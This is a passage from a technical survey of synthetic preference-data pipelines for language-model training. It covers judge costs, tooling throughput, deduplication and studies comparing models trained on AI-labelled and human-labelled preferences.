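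| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators read | 40 million | $0.10 | $4 |
| Generators write | 200 million | $0.50 | $100 |
| Judge reads | 250 million | $2 | $500 |
| Judge writes | 20 million | $10 | $200 |
| Total | | | $804 |

The judge accounts for 87% of the bill, although it writes only a tenth as many tokens as the generators. If a model at the generators' prices did the judging, the total would fall to $139. The way the judge compares the responses also changes the bill considerably:

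| Judging method | Calls per prompt | Judge reads | Judge writes | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together, once | 1 | 250 million | 20 million | $804 |
| Each response alone | 4 | 400 million | 20 million | $1,104 |
| All four together, in two orders | 2 | 500 million | 40 million | $1,504 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 12 | 1,800 million | 120 million | $4,904 |
| All four together, 32 votes | 32 | 8,000 million | 640 million | $22,504 |

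Judging in two orders nearly doubles the cost, and taking 32 votes multiplies it by 28. Most of the cost of the votes comes from the judge rereading the same text. Some services can return several answers to one prompt and charge for reading it only once. With such a service, 16 votes in each of two orders would cost $7,504 in total. If the service returns token probabilities and the judge answers without reasoning first, one call per order gives the split that the votes only estimate.

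Reasoning is expensive because the judge writes more. An extra 1,000 tokens per call would add $1,000, more than judging the pairs again in a second order does. The cost of each usable pair also depends on how many pairs the developer discards. If ties and failed checks remove 30%, each usable pair from the $804 run costs 1.1 cents instead of 0.8.

A developer who runs open models on rented processors pays by the hour. In the largest test described in *Matrix* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B generated 2 billion tokens in 4 hours and 17 minutes on 248 NVIDIA A100 processors, or about 1.9 million tokens per processor per hour. At that rate, the 200 million response tokens in the example would take 106 processor-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost $212, about twice the price assumed above. Newer processors are faster than the A100, but a rented processor costs the same whether it is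 busy or idle, so the saving depends on keeping it busy.

### Keeping the models busy

The length of a run is roughly the number of calls times the seconds per call, divided by the number of simultaneous calls. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture & Performance*, Data Designer allows four simultaneous calls per model by default. If each call takes 5 seconds, 400,000 calls would take 5.8 days at that setting but 2.2 hours with 256 simultaneous calls. NVIDIA reports that self-hosted servers can often handle 256 or more.

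Beyond some point, extra simultaneous calls only wait in the server's queue. Pradhan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SyGra* by having Qwen3 32B rephrase 10,000 texts on one server with two processors, with a limit of 500 tokens per reply. The run time fell steeply as they raised the number of simultaneous calls from 10 to about 500, then levelled off at 900 to 1,000 seconds and rose slightly at 5,000 calls. At that rate, the same server would need 10 to 11 hours for 400,000 replies of similar length. The paper presents the result as evidence of SyGra's efficiency, but it tested no other tool for comparison, and the plateau mainly reflects the model server's limit. SyGra can raise that limit by spreading calls over several servers.

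Commercial services set their own limits and reject calls above them with error code 429. Data Designer then cuts the number of simultaneous calls by a quarter, for example from 32 to 24, and pauses for two seconds unless the service specifies another delay. It adds one call after every 25 consecutive successes. Slowing down quickly and speeding up cautiously makes sense because a run that stays above the limit keeps wasting calls. NVIDIA's *Owning the Model Stack* compares this method to how internet connections adjust their speed.

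Slow rows can also leave processors idle. Suppose a batch has 50 rows, of which 49 take 10 seconds and one takes 60. If the next batch waits for the last row, the 50 slots are busy for an average of only 18% of the minute. Matrix avoids this by handling each row separately. A row's text, history and next step travel together as a message between small programs called agents, each with one role, such as generator or judge. The agents store nothing about the row, so any free copy of the next agent can continue the work. Separate servers run the language models.

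Wang and colleagues report that Matrix produced 2 to 15 times as many tokens per second as the systems they compared it with on the same hardware. When turning web documents into reasoning questions, it produced 2.1 times as many as a batch-based program. Early filters removed about 94% of the documents in that task, so some documents needed far more work than others. The gain would probably be smaller in a preference run, where every prompt goes through nearly the same steps and only the lengths of the responses vary. When simulating conversations between two agents, Matrix produced 6.8 times as many tokens per second as that task's official code, which used a single coordinator. Wang and colleagues did not compare Matrix with other general-purpose tools for building agent workflows.

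Data Designer removes some of the waiting in a similar way. *Async All the Way Down*, by Manoel, Mulepati and colleagues, explains that it schedules individual cells instead of whole columns, so the judge can start on one row while the generators are still writing others. NVIDIA's *Dev Notes* reports an average speed-up of 1.3 times, again the maker's own figure.

### Retries, lost rows and restarts

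Most failed calls are worth retrying. If 5% of the judge's replies are unreadable and the failures are independent, 5,000 of the 100,000 judgements fail on the first try, 250 after one retry, and about 12 after two. The retries add only about 5% to the judging cost. But failures often have a cause that retrying doesn't fix. For example, if a response contains its own ratings or JSON, the code that reads the judge's reply may fail every time.

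Data Designer restarts a failed exchange with a model up to five times by default. It drops rows with errors that retrying cannot fix, so a run can finish with fewer rows than requested. If more than half of the tasks fail, it stops the run, which limits the cost of a broken prompt or a wrong password. SyGra skips and logs records that do not match the required format. By default, CuratorKIT rejects a row if the judge call fails. Lexsi Labs' *CuratorKIT* warns that small judges often fail to return valid JSON.

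Missing rows can bias a dataset toward shorter responses, because longer ones take more time to generate and are more likely to be lost to a crash or time limit. This may have happened in Wang and colleagues' crash test, which stopped one agent every 12 minutes during a run of 200,000 conversations. The agents restarted within seconds, and the run lost only 4,080 conversations (2%), but it produced 13% fewer tokens than a run without crashes. The lost conversations would have to be about six times the average length to explain the whole gap, so other differences between the runs probably contributed. Matrix keeps a list of failed rows, and rerunning them removes most of the bias.

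Unless a tool saves its progress, restarting a long run means repeating finished work. Data Designer saves finished rows in groups of 1,000 by default and can resume from the last group on disk. SyGra also saves intermediate results and can continue from its last checkpoint. Data Designer resumes only if the configuration is compatible with the original, so a developer who changes the judge halfway may have to pay for the responses again. It is safer to save the responses as a finished dataset, then load them into a second workflow for judging. Filtering also belongs between the two workflows, since NVIDIA requires the number of rows to stay constant within a resumable Data Designer run.

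On its own, the Data Designer library runs as a single process. NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's library for preparing training data, can run it on many machines through Ray. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer Integration*, each machine receives a batch of rows and creates its own connection to the models. NeMo Curator uses Data Designer's preview command, which has no option to resume, so a developer should split the prompts into separate files and save each result.

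NeMo Curator reports the median number of tokens read and written per row. These figures help with budgeting, but the total cost depends on the mean. If nine responses in ten have 400 tokens and the tenth has 4,000, the median is 400 and the mean is 760, so an estimate based on the median would be just over half the true cost.

### Removing duplicates and recording decisions

The best time to remove duplicate prompts is before generating responses, because each copy costs as much to answer as the original. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe three ways that CuratorKIT finds duplicates. The first looks for identical text. The second, MinHash, breaks each text into overlapping three-character pieces and estimates what proportion of the distinct pieces in two texts appear in both. By default, it treats the texts as duplicates if that proportion is at least 85%. The third compares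 embeddings, so it can catch paraphrases. It stores the embeddings between runs, so it can also catch new prompts that repeat ones from earlier datasets.

For finished preference pairs, CuratorKIT's exact check compares the prompt and both responses, so it keeps different pairs that share a prompt. This helps a developer who wants several pairs per prompt, but the check cannot limit how often a prompt appears.

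CuratorKIT also attaches a history to each row. Every step adds its name and version, the time, a code that identifies the configuration, and notes. For a model call, the notes include the model's name and the number of tokens. Rejected rows go into a separate file with the reason and the step that rejected them.

A test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows why such a file is useful. They used 184 rows, some containing passwords and similar secrets, personal details or hostile language, and the rest clean as a control. The filter for secrets rejected every row, including the clean ones, yet they describe this as confirmation that the filter works. The filter checks for random-looking strings as well as known password formats, and they recommend less sensitive settings for ordinary prose. A developer who saw only an empty output might suspect the generator, but the rejection file would show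 that the filter had removed the rows.

Each row of a preference dataset should include the exact model versions, the order in which the judge saw the responses, and the judge's full reply. With the order and the reply, a developer can measure position bias or correct a parsing error without paying for new judgements.

### Making the pairs

Data Designer has eleven types of column but none for preference pairs, according to NVIDIA's *Columns*. A developer can build pairs from the available types:

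| Column | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Seed dataset | An existing prompt |
| Response A and response B | LLM text | One response from each generator |
| Order | Sampler | A random choice of which response comes first |
| Verdict | LLM structured | The judge's choice, in a fixed JSON format |
| Chosen and rejected | Expression | The two responses, sorted by verdict and order |

The random order column provides the shuffling that Distilabel's tutorial pipeline lacks. Two more expression columns can record which generator wrote each response. Data Designer's judge columns score text against a rubric, so a developer could also score each response separately and compare the scores. Its validation columns can run a developer's own function to check answers. The built-in check for Python and SQL uses a linter, a program that looks for suspicious code without running it, so it cannot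 confirm that the code gives the right result.

SyGra can export data in a format for DPO, but the developer has to write the judging step. CuratorKIT makes pairs directly. In one mode, the model writes both responses in a single call. In the other, it writes the chosen response first and then the rejected one at a higher temperature. A higher temperature makes a response more random but not always worse, so an optional judge can score both. With a threshold of 0.7, the chosen response must score at least 0.7 and the rejected response must score lower than 0.7.

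This rule doesn't account for the size of the gap between the two scores. It keeps a pair with scores of 0.71 and 0.69, which the judge scores almost equally, and drops one with scores of 0.95 and 0.72. Adding a minimum gap would help. CuratorKIT can also rewrite a chosen response that scores too low, while leaving the rejected one unchanged. As with CLAIR, patterns typical of the rewriting model then become clues to which response is the chosen one.

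Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the filters on question-and-answer data for SFT, so they did not measure how well the preference pairs work. Training on filtered data raised a measure of word overlap with reference answers by 3.1% when the generator had 1.7 billion parameters and by 0.5% when it had 4 or 8 billion.

| Tool | Design | Preference pairs | Scaling | Licence | Recent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
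| NeMo Data Designer | Columns in a configuration | Built from general columns | Simultaneous calls from one process | Apache 2.0 | 1.0.1 |
| NeMo Curator | Stages in a pipeline | Through Data Designer | Many machines, using Ray | Apache 2.0 | 26.04 (April 2026) |
| SyGra | Graph in YAML | DPO export; the developer adds the judge | Several model servers | Open source | Paper from August 2025 |
| CuratorKIT | Pipeline with filters and a history for each row | Built-in task | Simultaneous calls from one process | Free for non-commercial use | 0.1.22 |
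| Matrix | Messages between agents | The developer builds the workflow | Many machines, using Ray | Open source | Paper revised in April 2026 |

A company's choice of tool may depend on the licence. Lexsi Labs requires a separate licence for commercial use of CuratorKIT, although the paper calls it open source. NVIDIA also offers Data Designer as a service that runs jobs on several machines. Using the packaged version of *NeMo Data Designer* in production requires an NVIDIA AI Enterprise licence.

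Toolmakers' comparison tables are not always reliable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe Data Designer in their table as working only with NVIDIA's own model services, but NVIDIA also lists OpenAI and vLLM.

One process making a few hundred simultaneous calls is usually enough to send 100,000 prompts to commercial services, and at that scale Data Designer's control of rate limits is more useful than a cluster. Matrix better suits a team that already has hundreds of processors and is generating rows, such as long conversations with tools, that need very different amounts of work.

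## Models trained on synthetic and on human preferences compared

Synthetic pairs cost far less than human-labelled ones, but the saving only matters if they train a model about as well. The cleanest test is to have people and a judge model label the same pairs, train one model on each set of labels, and ask other people which model is better. Google researchers did this in 2023. Most later studies compare whole datasets, in which the prompts and responses differ as well as the labels.

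### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took response pairs that people had already labelled, from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project and Anthropic's public data, and relabelled them with Google's PaLM 2 Large. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the model wrote an assessment of the two responses before choosing one. For harmless dialogue, the prompt included two worked examples, and the model chose without explaining. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the better response, and averaged them over both orders of the responses to get a soft label.

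Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, and used each to train PaLM 2 Extra-Small with reinforcement learning. Three people rated each of about 2,000 test items. The raters ranked the summaries and the helpful replies without ties, and marked each reply in the third task as harmful or harmless. Because people tend to favour longer responses, Lee and colleagues also estimated what the results would be if the responses were equally long.

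| Result, as rated by people | Measured | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback beats SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback beats SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI feedback beats SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human feedback beats SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI feedback beats human feedback | 52% | 50% |
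| Harmless replies after SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies after human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies after AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

Models trained on AI feedback did as well as those trained on human feedback on summaries and helpfulness, and better on harmlessness. Yet the reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting human labels, with 67.8% accuracy on helpfulness against 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. Part of that gap may exist because the same pool of labellers supplied both the human training labels and the test labels.

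A much weaker judge also did surprisingly well. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, against 78.0% for the large model, and on 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the summaries were swapped. The model trained on its labels still beat SFT 68% of the time, or 59% at equal length, the same as with the large judge. A reward model trained on many noisy labels can apparently average out much of the noise. Label accuracy still matters, since in another experiment from the same paper, the more accurate of two sets of AI labels produced a significantly better model.

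### Copying the judge instead of asking it

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the feedback itself caused the gains reported for open models. Those models typically went through SFT on GPT-3.5 responses and then learned from preferences labelled by GPT-4. The second stage therefore introduced both a stronger model and a new training method, and either could explain the improvement.

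Their control was to use GPT-4 in the first stage. They took one set of prompts from ShareGPT and trained several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, in two ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 choosing between a GPT-3.5 response and the model's own
- SFT on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts, with no preference training

Training on GPT-4 feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points for most of the base models. But SFT on GPT-4's responses alone matched or beat this two-step procedure for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT responses and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

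GPT-4 also scored the finished models, using the same prompt as for the training labels. That should have helped the models trained on its preferences, so it is striking that they did not win. However, preference leakage could have favoured the models that had learned to write like GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even with perfect labels, training on comparisons between the student's own answers can only make the best of those answers more likely, while imitating the teacher brings the student straight to the teacher's level. This explanation fits on-policy pairs better than it fits their experiment, in which one response in each pair came from the teacher. A GPT-4 judge probably preferred GPT-4's response almost every time, so the labels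 would have added little to what the model had learned from SFT.

The base model affected the win rate more than the source of the responses in the training pairs. Llama 7B reached a 45.0% win rate after training on pairs built from its own responses and 47.6% after training on pairs built from Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own responses and 68.5% with Llama 7B's.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the argument does not apply to human feedback, because people often prefer answers that are better than the ones they write themselves. A model, however, can write an answer as easily as it can judge two, and often with less compute, because a judge has to read both responses.

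SFT on a teacher's responses can help only if the teacher is better than the student, but Geng and colleagues showed that DPO can also work with pairs from weaker models. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found the same contrast when it trained Qwen3 8B and Tülu 3 8B on pairs generated by Qwen3 4B and 1.7B. A developer with access to a much stronger model should therefore first try SFT on its responses. The case for preference pairs is strongest when no such model exists or when further SFT on its responses no longer helps.

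### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, although they estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. Banerjee and colleagues instead set equal budgets for human and synthetic data. They trained the base versions of OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for helpfulness and summarisation, using SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on the pairs.

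For the synthetic data, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B took on a persona, wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post, and produced two candidate responses. Qwen3-32B chose between them by a majority of 32 votes. At commercial token prices, a finished pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. The human data came from existing datasets and cost an estimated $1.30 per pair.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarisation |
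|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues scored the trained models by having gpt-oss-20b compare each model's responses with the preferred responses in a human-labelled test set of 2,048 prompts for each task. They trained every version twice, and the two runs gave curves of the same shape.

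On helpfulness, synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. With the $1,000 dataset, OLMo 3's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. HelpSteer3, the best human source, hardly improved the models at $1,000 or less. At $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for OLMo.

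On summarisation, models trained on human preferences never matched those trained on synthetic ones. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic pairs and 59% with human pairs. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human pairs and took about 6,000 to recover. With 12,000 human pairs, which cost $15,600, it reached 53%, still lower than the win rate achieved with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data.

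Combining human and synthetic pairs didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even the 95% split gives about 64,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs and only 9,500 human ones. At 99%, the numbers are close to equal. Almost every mixture did worse than the better source alone, and some did worse than both. Llama's summarisation win rate, for example, was between 52% and 56% for every mixture. These mixtures contained nearly all the human pairs in the $13,000 human-only dataset, so in such cases adding synthetic pairs made the result worse.

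Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from combining human and synthetic labels. Summaries produced using a reward model trained on both beat those from SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues found that starting a judge's self-training with human labels gave no clear advantage over using synthetic pairs throughout.

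### How far to trust the budget result

The first doubt is whether the scoring is reliable, because a model judged the results. The scoring model and the labelling judge came from different developers, which reduces the risk of preference leakage. Banerjee and colleagues also checked the scoring model's verdicts against those of two human annotators, both authors of the paper, on 50 comparisons per task, and against those of a second model judge on a larger set. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

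| Who agrees with whom | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| Annotator 1 and gpt-oss-20b | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Annotator 2 and gpt-oss-20b | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

The judge agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but agreement on summaries was low. With 50 comparisons, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is consistent with random guessing. The study's most one-sided result therefore comes from the task where people were least sure which response was better.

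The instructions for judging summaries may also have favoured the models trained on synthetic data. They put format and conciseness first, so a badly formatted summary, or one longer than the post, should lose to a shorter, tidy one even if the shorter one left more out. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, while those trained on human data averaged 213. Banerjee and colleagues take the shorter responses as evidence that length does not explain the synthetic advantage. That is reasonable for helpfulness, where judges usually favour longer responses, but these instructions favour short summaries. However, the model trained on mixed data wrote the shortest summaries, averaging 37 tokens, and did not win, so shortness alone was not enough.

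The price of human labels is also uncertain. The $1.30 figure comes from a 2022 Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful replies. Writing such a conversation is a different task from comparing two finished responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of checking an existing pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000 to $7,000 instead of $13,000. Banerjee and colleagues tested their conclusions only for prices from $1.00 to $1.60.

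But synthetic pairs could be cheaper too. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data, because of the 32 votes. One vote in each order would have brought the price below a tenth of a cent per pair. On summarisation, cheaper labels would not make the human data the better choice, because Qwen did better with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic pairs, which cost a few hundred dollars, than with a similar number of human ones.

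That leaves the responses as a likely cause. Lee and colleagues changed only the labels, while Banerjee and colleagues also changed the prompts and responses. Banerjee and colleagues' human-labelled summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 project, and their synthetic ones came from a model released in 2024. Every model was first trained to imitate the chosen responses, so much of the difference could come from better text to imitate, as Sharma and colleagues would predict. Having people label the synthetic pairs, or Qwen3-32B label the human ones, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the responses. Without such a test, the study is better evidence about which dataset to choose than about whether people or models give better labels.

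The study is also limited in scale. It used LoRA to train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and generated all the synthetic responses with a single 8-billion-parameter model. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger generator might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

### Human datasets that disagree

The result on helpfulness also depends on which human data the developer uses. Models trained on SHP, a set of Reddit comments, were worse than the untrained base models in all three families. Nobody labelled SHP for training. A comment counts as better if it scored higher than an earlier comment on the same post, which a joke can do as easily as a helpful answer. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to large differences in score did not fix the problem.

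Banerjee and colleagues mainly blame the preference signal. Lee and colleagues also tried SHP and found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI feedback after correcting for length. This suggests that the comments themselves are at least partly responsible.

Even carefully labelled human datasets differ in what their labels reward. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B when trained on each dataset's own labels.

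| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (people) | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful (people) | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings predicted each set of human labels better than the model trained on the other set of human labels did. Human preferences therefore vary between datasets, so there is no single standard for judging synthetic labels. This matters for the budget study, which trained models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on Anthropic's prompts.

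Broader comparisons of datasets generally favour synthetic ones. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B on 14 datasets and found that synthetic data usually beat both human-labelled and web-scraped data, especially on truthfulness. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and averaged each model's accuracy over seven benchmarks. The synthetic dataset UltraFeedback scored 68.8, compared with 68.2 for the human-labelled HelpSteer3, 63.6 for the human-labelled HelpSteer2 and 61.7 for a set of 100,000 human votes from the website Chatbot Arena.

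Human preferences clearly did better on the benchmark made of real users' preferences, where the Chatbot Arena votes came first with 69.4 and UltraFeedback scored 64.4. The average obscures this result. The test votes came from the same website, which gave the Chatbot Arena data an advantage. Still, a developer who wants to please a particular group of users has good reason to collect that group's judgements. None of these comparisons matched the datasets for size or response quality.

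### Sending people the hard pairs

When human and synthetic data are pooled, people label some pairs that a model could have labelled correctly. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) try to find the pairs that the judge probably got wrong and ask people to label only those.

Xu and colleagues have GPT-4o label every pair, train a reward model on the labels, and then use the model to score the same pairs. If the model scores the chosen response far higher than the rejected one, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If it scores the rejected response higher, the label conflicts with the pattern. They automatically flip the labels that conflict most strongly and send the next most suspicious pairs to people. The next reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs and the pairs whose labels seem most reliable. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the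 final reward model labels the entire dataset.

People supplied 6% of the labels for Anthropic's dialogues and 7% for the Reddit summaries. Xu and colleagues then trained models with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the SFT model.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, dialogues | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
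| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All from people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting the human labels worked better than assigning them at random, and slightly better than using them throughout. Xu and colleagues think the final reward model smoothed out some of the noise in the human labels. Djuhera and colleagues got a similar benefit by dropping labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores.

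Besides choosing the right pairs, the method needed two further steps. One repeats each human-labelled pair four times in the training data so that the many AI labels do not outweigh it. The other leaves out the AI-labelled pairs that look least reliable. In a test on the dialogues, five rounds with both steps raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without them, it reached only 75.8%, barely more than with no human labels. The plain mixtures that failed for Lee and Banerjee used neither step.

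The experiments used no new annotators. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets and were revealed only when the method selected an example for human labeling. The accuracies are also suspiciously high. They reach 91.8% on the dialogues, while Lee and colleagues' reward models predicted human labels on the dialogues 76.0% of the time for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Xu and colleagues may have used cleaner labels, in which case ordinary data would need more than 6% human effort.

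Liu and colleagues used a related approach on a far larger scale. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months to build a trusted set of labelled pairs. Whenever the current reward model got one of these pairs wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. When the model was right but had less than full confidence, the system retrieved fewer: four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the resulting reward models helped filter a pool of 40 million pairs down to 26 million without further human work.

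In an experiment on the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9 points. Human filtering raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model.

The annotators had a lot of help, though. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. When they also had model-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed, they improved it by 1.1 points. Adding search engines and language models to check facts and run code raised the gain to 3.2 points. The method therefore depends on careful annotators with good tools, which are expensive, and hurried labelling by unaided people would have improved the score very little. All these figures measure reward models,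 not the chat models that would be trained with them.

A developer can also use a model's internal activations to reduce the number of human labels needed. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a small classifier called a probe uses those activations and about a hundredth of the full dataset's human labels to label the remaining pairs. In a small test on Anthropic's dialogues, people compared the resulting models. With IPO, a relative of DPO, the model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons against one trained on all 50,000 original labels. With DPO, it lost to the model trained on the original labels but clearly beat one trained on random labels. The result therefore depended on the training method as well as the labels.

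Commercial and open developers have divided the work between humans and models more simply. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes how NVIDIA trained a reward model on 10,000 human-labelled pairs and then tried it as a judge of synthetic pairs. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles images and text, describes the reverse order, in which reward models rank the responses first and annotators start from that ranking. This saves time, but annotators may simply accept the model's ranking, in which case the developer pays for human labels that carry the model's bias.
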